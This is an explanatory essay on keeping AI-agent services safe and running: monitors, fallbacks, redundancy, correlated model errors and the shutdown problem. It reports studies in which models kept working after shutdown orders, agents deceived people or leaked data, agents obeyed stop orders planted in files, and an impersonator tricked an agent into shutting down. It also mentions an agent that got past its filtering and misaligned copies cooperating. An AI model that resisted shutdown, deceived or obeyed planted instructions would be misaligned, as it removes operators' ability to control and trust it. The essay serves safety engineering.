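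In 72 test runs, the monitor flagged 36 of the 38 that ended in a violation (94.7 percent), on average 3.7 steps in advance. It also flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8 percent). A language model that judged each step separately flagged 52.6 percent of the runs that ended in a violation and 38.2 percent of the safe runs.

The monitor's accuracy may come mostly from knowing the type of task. Across all 357 runs in the study, every communication task and 80 percent of the data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 3 to 4 percent of the others. A rule that flagged only communication and data-handling tasks, before they started, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (96.8 percent) and falsely flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7 percent). Some violations may also not have been real, because the labels depended on which tools the agent used. An email sent after the agent read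 private data could count as a leak even if the agent had removed the private parts.

A warning of 3.7 steps may also be short. If each step takes ten seconds, the operator has 37 seconds, which is enough for a program to cancel queued jobs but not for a person to read the agent's history and decide what to do.

### False alarms and missed faults

More than half of the test runs ended in a violation, but violations should be much rarer in normal use. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day and 100 end in a violation. A monitor with the same error rates would catch about 95 of them and miss 5. It would also raise about 1,170 false alarms, so only 7.5 percent of its alarms would be real. At five minutes per alarm, staff would need about 105 hours to review each day's alarms. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that a badly calibrated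 monitor can overwhelm operators as well as miss failures. Staff who see about twelve false alarms for every real one may well dismiss the real ones too.

Dhodapkar and Pishori suggest a lower alarm threshold for a medical agent than for a coding assistant, because its mistakes are more serious. This is right only if the medical agent can stop safely. If stopping it endangers patients, a lower threshold endangers them more often. The operator could require approval for each action after a weak alarm, and hand over completely to the fallback only after a strong one.

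The grace period can make false alarms almost harmless. In the pumping example, if an alarm stops the agent and an engineer can show within 30 minutes that it was false, the agent restarts well before the town's tanks are empty. Checking alarms faster therefore helps even where nobody can improve the monitor.

In Simplex systems, an overly cautious monitor can also cause needless handovers. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tries to reduce these handovers by letting the trusted and untrusted parts share some information about what the sensors detect. The designers then have to make sure that bad information from the untrusted part can't cause errors in the trusted one.

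Missed faults are harder to handle, since nobody knows about them until the harm appears. A 5 percent miss rate on ordinary mistakes is also weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch a misaligned agent, which may learn what the monitor overlooks. The most dangerous actions therefore need a safeguard that works even when the monitor misses a fault, such as a spending limit enforced by the bank.

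### When the monitor fails

If a monitor crashes, the system should treat the missing answer as a rejection. Black-Box Simplex does this when a check takes too long. For an agent, the operator could make each permission expire after ten seconds unless the monitor renews it, and have the fallback start when the renewals stop. The fallback must be able to run without the monitor, as a float switch on a water pump can.

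A monitor that keeps running but approves everything is more dangerous, because the system appears healthy. Operators can test for this by submitting known bad proposals that the system is set not to carry out. Suppose a monitor normally catches 95 percent of these and gets 20 a day. It would miss five or more by chance on only about one day in 400, so five misses in a day are good reason to treat it as broken.

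The monitor should also share as little as possible with the agent. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running untrusted controllers on separate hardware so that they can't crash the monitor's computer. Bensalem and colleagues point out that leading language models learn from much of the same data, so using a different model as the monitor helps less than it seems to. A simple program that checks a payment against a fixed limit doesn't share the model's blind spots, though it can check far less.

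A faulty monitor can also reject everything, which would send every agent it supervises to its fallback at once. The operator should therefore install a new version of the monitor for a few agents first and keep the old version ready.

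## Keeping the work going: reduced service and redundancy

Handing over to a fallback protects people from a faulty agent, but they may still need its work done. For example, a town still needs water after its pumping agent stops. To keep a service going, its operator needs a way to detect that the agent has failed, a second channel (another complete means of doing the job), a switch that transfers control to it, and enough separation that one cause does not disable both.

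A good backup helps less when the system sometimes fails to detect a fault or switch over. For example, if an agent fails on 1 percent of days and its backup works 99 percent of the time, the town loses the service on 0.01 percent of days with perfect switching. If detection and switching work only 95 percent of the time, it loses the service on about 0.06 percent of days, and even a perfect backup would only reduce that to 0.05 percent.

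### Spare agents and voting agents

A standby agent takes over when the main one fails. A hot standby runs all the time and follows the work, so it can take over in seconds. A cold standby has to start up and read the records first, which uses up some of the grace period. Neither helps if the failure goes undetected. A crash is easy to detect, but an agent that pays the wrong supplier may appear to be working normally.

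Running two agents on the same task and comparing their answers catches many such mistakes. But if the answers differ, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, give this as one reason duplicating a driverless car's main software does not make the car safe. The duplicates may also fail from the same cause, and someone still has to show that the software itself is safe.

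With three agents, the system can act on any answer that two of them share, so the work continues when one is wrong or doesn't answer. The table compares these arrangements for hypothetical agents that each give a wrong answer on 1 percent of tasks and no answer on another 1 percent. It assumes that they fail independently and that any two wrong answers match.

| Arrangement | A wrong action goes ahead | Nothing happens |
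|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1% | 1% |
| One agent, with a standby that answers when it is silent | 1.01% | 0.01% |
| Two agents that must agree | 0.01% | 3.95% |
| Three agents, two of which must agree | 0.03% | 0.09% |

Requiring two agents to agree works well for deleting backups, where a delay does little harm, but poorly for running pumps, because it would stop the work on one task in 25. Two-out-of-three voting works well for both, but it triples the running cost and needs a voter that doesn't fail.

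Voting also needs answers that a program can compare. Three agents can vote on a pump's speed or on whether to approve a payment, but if they each draft a contract, all three drafts will differ. The program that compares the answers has to carry out the action itself, because if each agent did so, a supplier might be paid three times.

### A driverless car with two simpler backups

Boeing's 777 airliner uses three full channels and a voter for its flight controls. Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, judged this too expensive for cars and designed a cheaper system with one full driving channel and two simpler ones. The safety channel has its own sensors, network and computer, and stays on hot standby. The emergency channel uses no sensors and can only brake.

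| Mode | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | nothing | continues its trip |
| Detour | the safety channel has a fault | drives normally to the nearest repair shop, using the main channel |
| Comfort Stop | the main channel has a fault, or the car has left its design domain | pulls over gently, using the safety channel |
| Safe Stop | the main controller or its network has failed | pulls over quickly or stops in its lane, using the safety channel |
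| Emergency Stop | both channels have faults | brakes as hard as it can, without looking |

The design can handle several faults in a row. Suppose a sensor fails, and then the software that monitors it fails before reporting the problem. The main controller detects that the monitor is faulty and shuts down the driving software, and the safety channel begins a Comfort Stop. If the safety channel's computer then fails, the main controller detects that it has gone silent and brakes.

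Before a Safe Stop, the safety channel cuts power to the main controller, because a broken controller may keep sending commands. Similarly, an operator should revoke a failed AI agent's access before the standby starts, or both may issue orders from the same account.

Fu and colleagues used a computer to check every state that a model of the design could reach, more than a billion. They proved, among other things, that exactly one healthy component is always in control. The check also found a fault that road tests would probably have missed. An earlier version of the design worked when the network could hold one or two waiting messages, but it could lock up when there was room for three, because reports about a failed safety sensor filled the network and blocked the command to begin the detour. An agent's operator could make the same mistake by sending alarms and switching commands through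 one queue.

The proof covers the switching logic but not the equipment. It rests on assumptions that the designers of a real system would have to justify: the system detects every fault, switching is instant and never fails, the power stays on, and some mode remains available for every combination of faults that occurs.

The design also does less than its name suggests. In Stolte and colleagues' terms, only Detour mode is fail-operational, because the car keeps its full performance. The other three modes end with the car stopped. Stopping would not be enough for a town's pumps, which need a backup that keeps pumping.

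### What shared causes do to the arithmetic

If two agents each fail on 1 percent of tasks and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 percent of tasks. But if 30 percent of each agent's failures come from causes that affect both, such as an ambiguous instruction or a flaw in a model they share, those causes alone make both agents fail on 0.3 percent of tasks. Chance overlap among the remaining failures adds about 0.005 percent of tasks. Over 100,000 tasks, the operator should expect both agents to fail on about 300 instead of 10.

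Adding more agents does not reduce the 0.3 percent if the shared causes affect them too. The operator can halve it by making the agents fail half as often or by halving the proportion of failures they share.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a more general formula, which also works when the agents have different error rates:

joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

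Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the agents always fail together. With error rates of 1 percent and a correlation of 0.3, the first term is 0.01 percent and the second is 0.297 percent, so almost all the risk comes from the correlation. With the same correlation but error rates of 30 percent, the first term would be 9 percent and the second 6.3 percent, so independence matters most when the agents are already good.

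### Programs written separately

In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and did not talk to one another. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

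*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the programmers. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the entrance test. On a million new cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Changing the model or the programming language often made no difference. Many of the programs contained the same error, drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

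Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed on 387 of the million cases, and the average group of three failed on 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all the failures. Voting could not correct the mistake about circles when most programs in a group made it.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found smaller gains on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, but no combination beat the best single model. The increase was 43 percent of what independent failures would have allowed, and when all three programs came from one model, the figure was 27 percent. Rewording the prompt had almost no effect, so giving three copies of a model different instructions adds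 little protection.

### Different models, same mistakes

Models also share mistakes when they answer questions. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting can't identify which one.

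Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. In one test the correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

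A vote among models cannot produce a right answer that none of them gave, and an operator who measures correlations between pairs of models may underestimate how often they all fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2 percent. The correlations between pairs predicted only about 2 percent. The 5.2 percent estimate is rough because it rests on just 17 problems.

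Choosing models from different families has limited benefit. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, it lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced the rate at which both models accepted a false claim only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method of reading the models' judgements, using different families raised this rate slightly. These models made many errors, which limits how much a lower correlation can reduce joint errors. By the formula above, the same change in correlation for two agents with error rates of 1 percent would cut their joint error rate from 0.37 to 0.27 percent. That reduction is worthwhile, but the joint error rate would still be 27 times that of independent agents.

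Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones in these tests, but the evidence conflicts on whether their mistakes overlap less. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, but Nogueira's team found that the strongest models failed in more distinctive ways. The first result comes largely from multiple-choice tests and the second from running programs, so the answer may depend on the task. An operator should measure the overlap on the work the agents will do.

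Part of this measurement can be done without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett's team put a claim and its opposite to both models separately. If both models accept both claims, they have certainly both accepted a false claim. The operator of a pumping station could ask two agents whether a valve is open and, separately, whether it is closed. This check can prove that a pair of agents is unreliable, but it can't prove that a pair is sound because it misses agents that consistently give the same wrong answer.

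### Semantic Quorum Assurance

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) uses a panel of models to approve changes to cloud infrastructure. It describes an agent that has to free up disk space and finds a folder of backups labelled "active". The agent takes the label to mean that the backups are still in progress and deletes them, but they are the database's only restore points. Ordinary access controls allow the deletion because the agent has permission to delete files and the command is valid.

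With the panel in place, the agent can only propose the deletion. The system picks two, four or seven reviewers, depending on how much damage the change could do. The reviewers run on different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or backup specialist. They see the proposal and the evidence for it but cannot change anything. A separate gate carries out the change only if enough of them approve and no reviewer in a critical role confidently objects.

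In the main test, the panel approved 0.3 percent of unsafe changes, or about 2 of 600 trials, while an agent reviewing its own proposals approved 18.5 percent. The panel also rejected fewer safe changes, 3.1 percent compared with 8.7 percent. A panel of copies of one model approved 21.0 percent of unsafe changes, so it was no better than self-review. Giving the first panel's reviewers generic roles raised its approval rate for unsafe changes to 14.8 percent, which suggests that telling each reviewer what to look for matters a great deal.

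He and Yu used self-review as a baseline, which is weak, and did not test a good independent reviewer working alone, which matched or beat the panel in Kohli's study. They also generated the scenarios from templates, labelled them themselves and left the ambiguous ones out of the main results. In a simulation where all the reviewers failed together, unsafe approvals rose to 8.4 percent.

The panel typically took between 1.5 and 4 seconds, and a high-risk review cost about 8 cents. The delay and cost are modest for important changes, but the panel is too slow for decisions made many times a second. At a company that makes 1,000 safe changes a day, it would also wrongly block about 31 of them.

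The panel blocks dangerous changes, but it doesn't keep a service running. If the models are unavailable, no panel can form and changes stop. This is safe while the infrastructure can run unchanged, but not when it needs an urgent repair. He and Yu therefore include an emergency route that lets a person act without the panel, with strong identity checks and a later audit.

### Doing less

If a second agent is likely to share the first one's mistakes, a simpler backup may be safer than an equally capable one. Törngren and colleagues recommend this for cars, where the backup channel only has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. An agent's backup can likewise do just a small part of the job.

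A weaker model could take over when the main one is unavailable. Perez writes that Claude Fable 5 was released with classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic built this to prevent misuse, not to handle faults, but it shows that a service can switch models one request at a time without stopping. Many users had a weaker model to fall back on during the June 2026 withdrawal. That fallback would not have helped if the company's servers had failed, and a weaker model may share the stronger model's blind spots.

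A backup that follows fixed rules shares fewer of the agent's weaknesses. A program that reorders last week's quantities for a supermarket won't misread an email, but it will order too much ice cream when the weather turns cold. Fixed rules work best for jobs that change slowly, and somebody has to update them when the job changes.

People can handle cases that no rule covers, but they work more slowly than an agent. Suppose a hospital's agent books 900 appointments a day, 120 of them urgent, and the clerks can book 150 by hand. If the agent stops, the clerks can keep the urgent bookings going as long as they have a current list of patients and know which cases are urgent. They can't do this if the only list is inside the agent's software. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and test whether they can restore them.

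Perez would also make hospitals, banks and utilities legally responsible for maintaining a minimum service, such as triaging patients or authorising payments, when their AI is interrupted. Neither existing continuity rules nor AI laws require this. Each sector would set its own minimum. Regulators would need their own plan for working without the systems they might order stopped.

### When copies share a goal

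Redundancy works best against faults that affect one channel at a time. If a server crashes, a copy of the agent on another server can take over. But every copy would share a misaligned goal, because training puts the goal in the model's weights and all copies have the same weights. The studies above measure ordinary mistakes, so what follows is an inference from how models work.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a goal that would make it sabotage the pumps. Running three copies that vote on every command reduces the risk from a crashed server, but the chance of sabotage is still 5 percent because the copies would vote the same way. If the operator used three unrelated models, each with its own 5 percent chance, the chance that two or more had such a goal would be about 0.7 percent. That figure is optimistic because developers use similar data and training methods.

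Unlike random faults, copies could also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did in the July attack on Hugging Face. A standby agent that shares the main agent's goal might continue the plan after the operator has stopped the main agent, in which case redundancy would make the plan harder to stop.

Different models would not necessarily help one another, since their goals might conflict, and this is a good reason to use a reviewer from another developer. But a low error correlation is weak evidence that the models will fail independently, since a misaligned model may behave well only during tests. To guard against faults of this kind, at least one channel should contain no language model. It could be a float switch, for example, which has no goals that it could share with the agent.

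### Stopping any agent while the service continues

Together, these arrangements can let an operator stop any agent at any time without stopping the service. For the town's pumps, the design might work as follows.

1. A database outside the agents holds the tank levels, the pump settings and the list of unfinished actions.
2. Only one agent at a time has permission to command the pumps. The permission expires every minute unless a simple control program renews it.
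3. To stop the agent, the operator tells the control program not to renew the permission, or to withdraw it immediately. The pumps hold the last speed that passed a safety check.
4. The control program then gives the permission to a standby agent that runs on another developer's model. This agent reads the database and deals with the unfinished actions before it issues new commands.
5. If the operator trusts neither agent, float switches run the pumps, and the crew handles anything the switches can't, such as a burst pipe.

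Each agent here is fail-safe, because it stops performing its function when it loses permission. The water service is fail-operational if the standby is as good as the main agent, and fail-degraded if the town has to rely on the switches. The control program should be ordinary software, small enough to check thoroughly, because every handover depends on it.

The main benefit is that the operator can stop an agent on much weaker evidence. In the earlier pumping example, a stop cost $200,000 and was worth it only if the fault was more than 4 percent likely to do harm. If float switches reduce that cost to $5,000 in wasted electricity, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent, and the operator can stop the agent first and investigate afterwards.

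Suppose also that the switches, the standby agent and the crew's practice sessions cost $60,000 a year. They save $195,000 each time the operator has to stop the agent, so they pay for themselves if that happens at least once about every three years. If it happens once in ten years, they cost the town more than they save and serve as insurance, which a council that has never seen the agent fail may decide to cancel.

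Besides its expense, the design has two drawbacks. The standby agent needs its own access to the pumps, which gives attackers a second way in. The operator also has to rehearse the handover, which can itself go wrong. For its first rehearsal, a town might switch to the standby for an hour on a mild weekday, with the crew at the pumps.

Some work has no simpler version to fall back on. If an attacker's agents are probing a network thousands of times a minute, fixed rules will miss new kinds of attack and people will be too slow to respond. The only effective substitute for the defending agent may be another language model, with many of the same weaknesses. The defender can still plan, before an attack begins, to reduce what needs protecting. A hospital, for example, could prepare to disconnect everything except the systems it needs overnight.

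## When an agent built to keep going must also accept being stopped

When nothing else can do an agent's work, its operator may be tempted to tell it to keep going whatever happens. Engineers can build an autopilot to work through faults without worrying that it will resist the pilot who switches it off, because an autopilot doesn't weigh whether to obey. But an AI agent chooses its next action by working out what would serve its instructions. If it is told to keep a town's pumps running no matter what, an order to stop is an obstacle to the job, just as a jammed valve is.

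An agent need not value its own survival to resist being stopped. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine that has to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has some reason to prevent that, as it would with almost any other goal.

### Why a useful agent may resist

Agents that learn from rewards can come to avoid interruption even if nobody intends it. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, as it does on half of the trips, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

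Their remedy is to let an interruption temporarily replace the robot's behaviour, and to have the robot learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. In situation s, the robot takes action a with probability:

θI(s) × π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θI(s)) × π(a|s)

Here π is the behaviour the robot has learned, π_INT is the behaviour an interruption imposes (such as standing still), and I(s) is the designers' rule for when to interrupt. The factor θ limits how often an interruption takes effect. It starts below 1 so the robot can still explore, then rises towards 1.

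Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates an action's value from the best action that could follow it, so a forced stop does not lower the estimate. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually followed, even if it was forced, so it needs to be modified. The proof for Q-learning assumes that the robot can get from any situation to any other, so it does not cover irreversible mistakes.

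A language model can also read about a stop and reason about it, even if its training ignored interruptions. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare for an interruption. It would schedule the midnight deletion job in the earlier database example without a second check, so the behaviour imposed by the interruption has to include cleaning up.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Thornley's proof that these requirements conflict. The proof rests on six assumptions about the agent, including that its preferences are consistent, that it plans ahead, and that it cares about what happens but not about whether it meddled with the button.

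Suppose such an agent values carrying on at 100 and being off at 0, and the operator has a 10 percent chance of pressing the off button. Leaving the button alone is worth 90 to the agent. Cutting the chance to 1 percent is worth 99, so the agent will do that if it can. If it valued being off more than carrying on, it would press the button itself. It would have to value both equally to have no reason to interfere, and that balance would fail as soon as the work became slightly more valuable.

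Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that somebody has seen a danger, and an agent that cares what people want has a further reason to comply. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when told to.

This answer works well for most agents but less well for one with a duty to keep going. If its operator has said that the pumps must never stop and then tells the agent to stop, the agent may conclude that the operator really wants it to follow the first instruction. The agent may be right if the operator doesn't know that the tanks are nearly empty.

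Some researchers try to remove the motive to resist being stopped by training agents to have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in simple grid games to collect as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, without favouring longer games. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent can press a button to extend a game from two moves to five. The trained agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra moves would bring.

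Thorstad calls this loss of performance a high "safety tax". An agent with no preference about how long it runs would also have no reason to renew its server rental, so somebody else would have to keep it running.

### Giving the agent a goal of shutting down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops an unorthodox proposal to give an agent the primary goal of shutting itself down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The agent works inside two nested sandboxes (isolated environments). The inner one is deliberately weak, so an agent with any ability that would worry the developers can escape it and reach a shutdown button just outside. An agent too weak to reach the button does the useful work instead.

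One option could be a public web page that switches the agent off when it visits. The OpenAI agent that got past its internet filtering in September would have used the gap to end its own run if its primary goal had been to switch itself off this way and it had pursued that goal as intended.

Conitzer shows that the scheme would prevent dangerous systems under four assumptions, which the paper calls rather strong. Developers have to anticipate every dangerous ability, abilities must not grow in large jumps, the agent has to press the button immediately, and people have to stop building stronger systems once it does. A company whose agent keeps switching itself off may instead strengthen the inner sandbox until the agent continues working.

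The scheme is also poorly suited to continuous work. Conitzer imagines people coming to depend on a system that keeps failing to shut itself down, until one day it succeeds. They could go back to an earlier model, but if the newer one learned how to shut itself down from a widely published discovery, the earlier one might now do the same. If a town relied on such an agent for its water, the safety mechanism would cause the emergency. The agent would also have no reason to question a stranger's order to stop.

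### What the experiments measured

Published rates of shutdown resistance run from zero to 97 percent, largely because researchers have counted different things.

The highest figures come from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still solved later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives 97 percent for Grok 4 and more than 100,000 trials in total. The Grok 4 figures presumably differ because they come from different versions of the test.

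In the basic version, the models had an instruction to solve the problems but none to allow the shutdown. Adding an instruction to allow it cut the rate of resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when the prompt made clear that the shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2 percent when the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority over "literally any other instruction". A Google DeepMind team later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also telling them how to comply.

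Most of these models therefore stopped when told which instruction took priority. If an operator tells an agent never to let the pumps stop, the priority becomes unclear again.

In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put 21 agents into realistic work scenarios that contained no malicious instructions, and had another model judge whether each agent did something harmful, such as deceiving somebody or leaking private data. In scenarios built around a motive to resist shutdown or restrictions, the agents did something harmful 15.8 percent of the time on average. This figure measures harmful behavior, not how often agents refused to stop. The average across all motives was 20.9 percent, and it was 26 percent where a harmful shortcut would save effort.

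*AM-Bench* (2026) found the reverse in ten frontier models, which misbehaved more under threats to themselves or their goals than under other threats. The benchmark has only 35 scenarios, and either result could depend on how the scenarios were written.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the situation of an operator who wants to stop a working agent. The researchers inserted a stop order at various points in records of agents doing programming tasks and asked seven current models to respond. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from the authorised operator. The researchers ran 63,000 of these tests and counted postponing the stop, refusing it or continuing the task as non-compliance. Non-compliance rates were 0.8 and 3.6 percent on two sets of benchmark tasks and 1.4 percent on recorded sessions with real developers.

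They also ran the benchmark tests without the signature check. In a separate test, they hid false stop orders in files and query results that the agents read while working. The correct response was to continue. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the higher rate.

| Model | Did not obey a genuine order, with signature check | Did not obey a genuine order, without check | Obeyed a false order hidden in data, without check |
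|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine orders but almost never obeyed a false one, while Gemini did the opposite. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be doubt that the order is genuine. With the check available, Fable 5 obeyed every genuine order on this benchmark. Qwen seldom used the check and still doubted many genuine orders.

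Suspicion does not explain all of the non-compliance. In the developer sessions, 61 percent of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had received confirmation that the order was genuine. Kimi confirmed one order and then postponed the stop because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". The operator should decide whether the agent may finish its current step, so an order to stop should include that decision.

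Agents that fail to stop often give no sign of refusing, so an operator who watches only for refusals would miss many of them. In the runs without a signature check, 77 percent of the non-compliant agents neither refused nor asked for more time, and most carried on with the task.

The low rates for current models are encouraging, but the test has limits. It measures what an agent does after being told to stop, not whether it would try to prevent the order. It covers only goals given in the agents' instructions, and a goal acquired in training might produce more resistance. The programming tasks and maths problems also didn't involve a service that people needed, so the rates may be higher for an agent that knows stopping will cut off a town's water.

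Even a low rate matters when a company stops many agents at once. At 3.6 percent, an order to stop 1,000 agents would leave 36 still working. The program around each agent must therefore be able to enforce the stop without the agent's cooperation.

### Orders to stop from the wrong person

An agent that obeys every order to stop is easy to sabotage. In the case mentioned earlier, the stranger who took the name of an agent's owner was one of twenty researchers who spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the impersonation failed at first. In the channel where the stranger had already made suspicious requests, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID did not match the owner's. The stranger then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation, and the agent accepted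 the name and the order to shut down.

Another researcher, who used no false name, got the same agent to agree to leave the chat server by rejecting every other remedy it offered. The agent had published six people's names without their consent, including the researcher's. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied whenever somebody new addressed it because it had no way to halt itself. A single message from its owner reversed the decision to leave.

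A false order can also spread. A third researcher persuaded the agent to follow a set of rules in a document that the researcher could edit. After an edit, the agent tried to get other agents to shut down and shared the document with them.

A digital signature would have exposed the impersonation. The operator signs each order with a secret key, and a program with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that key and that nobody has altered the order. Biyani and colleagues sign the order together with the task's identifier and the time, so nobody can reuse a genuine order in another task. The surrounding program should check the signature, because an agent may skip the check, as Qwen usually did. A signature doesn't help if somebody steals the key or if the authorised operator is mistaken.

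Authentication also blocks people who have a good reason to stop a machine. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, but if it required a password, riders without the password could not use it to help someone who was caught. Even a button that anyone can press may not be enough. Perez describes how, in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the button. He died ten days later.

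The proof required to stop an agent should therefore depend on how much harm a false stop would do. In the pumping example, the town would need strict authentication if nothing else could run the pumps. With float switches in place, the town could let anyone at the station pause the agent. Restarting the agent, deleting its files or switching off the float switches would still require a signed order.

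### Who should have the duty to keep going

One way to resolve the conflict is to make the surrounding service responsible for continuity, and never an individual agent. This goes beyond what these researchers propose. The water company would have to keep the water running, while the agent would only have to set the pump speeds well while it has permission and stop when the permission ends. The agent's instructions should not require it to keep the water running no matter what.

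This removes the contradiction between the agent's orders. Whether the agent agrees with a stop also matters less, because the company has already arranged for something else to take over. An agent trained to have no preference about how long it runs would suit this role, since the company would look after its server.

An agent may know better than the operator. If the operator is about to cut off a hospital's water by mistake, an agent that refuses could save lives. But an operator can't easily distinguish a well-founded refusal from a misaligned agent's excuse.

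Suppose 50 of every 1,000 orders to stop are mistakes that cost $200,000 each, and giving agents the right to refuse would prevent them all, saving $10 million. If 2 of the 1,000 orders go to a misaligned agent that refuses and then does $5 million of harm, the right to refuse saves nothing overall. If 10 do, it loses $40 million, and nobody knows how many really would.

Letting the agent warn the operator would keep much of the benefit. When an order arrives, the agent could report once that the tanks hold only 20 minutes of water, and the operator would have a minute to withdraw the order before the program enforced it. The operator should check the claim against the tank's own gauge, because a misaligned agent could lie. In the scenarios that Chen and colleagues built around deception, agents acted deceptively 37 percent of the time.

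Moving the duty to keep going from the agent to the service does not create a substitute for the agent where none exists. If only a language model can defend a hospital's network against an attack, the hospital can either stop a faulty defender and lose its protection or leave it running and accept the danger. The arrangement at least leaves that choice to a person, as long as somebody with the authority to make it is available. The hospital must decide in advance what happens when nobody is.

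The arrangement also fails if the standby shares the agent's model, because one fault or one government order can then disable both. A false order could also stop many agents at once. If 20 towns run their pumps on a model as easy to deceive as Gemini was in the planted-order test, and all 20 agents read the same weather file with a false stop order in it, most could stop on the same morning. The standby agents might then read the file and stop too.

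Many companies use one agent to coordinate others, and they may also give the coordinator the duty to keep the service running. It could then restart an agent that the operator has just stopped, or pass the unfinished work to a copy, without intending to defy anybody. The coordinator needs the same limited duty as the agents below it. People have to be responsible for keeping the service running, and they can use ordinary software to do it.

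Changing an agent's instructions does not remove goals it acquired in training, and Russell argues that even a modest task gives an agent some reason to avoid being stopped. The company therefore still needs a way to stop the agent that works even if it resists.

A fallback costs money every year. A company that has cancelled its backup crew will be tempted to replace it with a free instruction that the agent must never stop, and to call the service reliable. An inspector could check for this by reading the agent's instructions, then asking the company to stop the agent and show what takes over.
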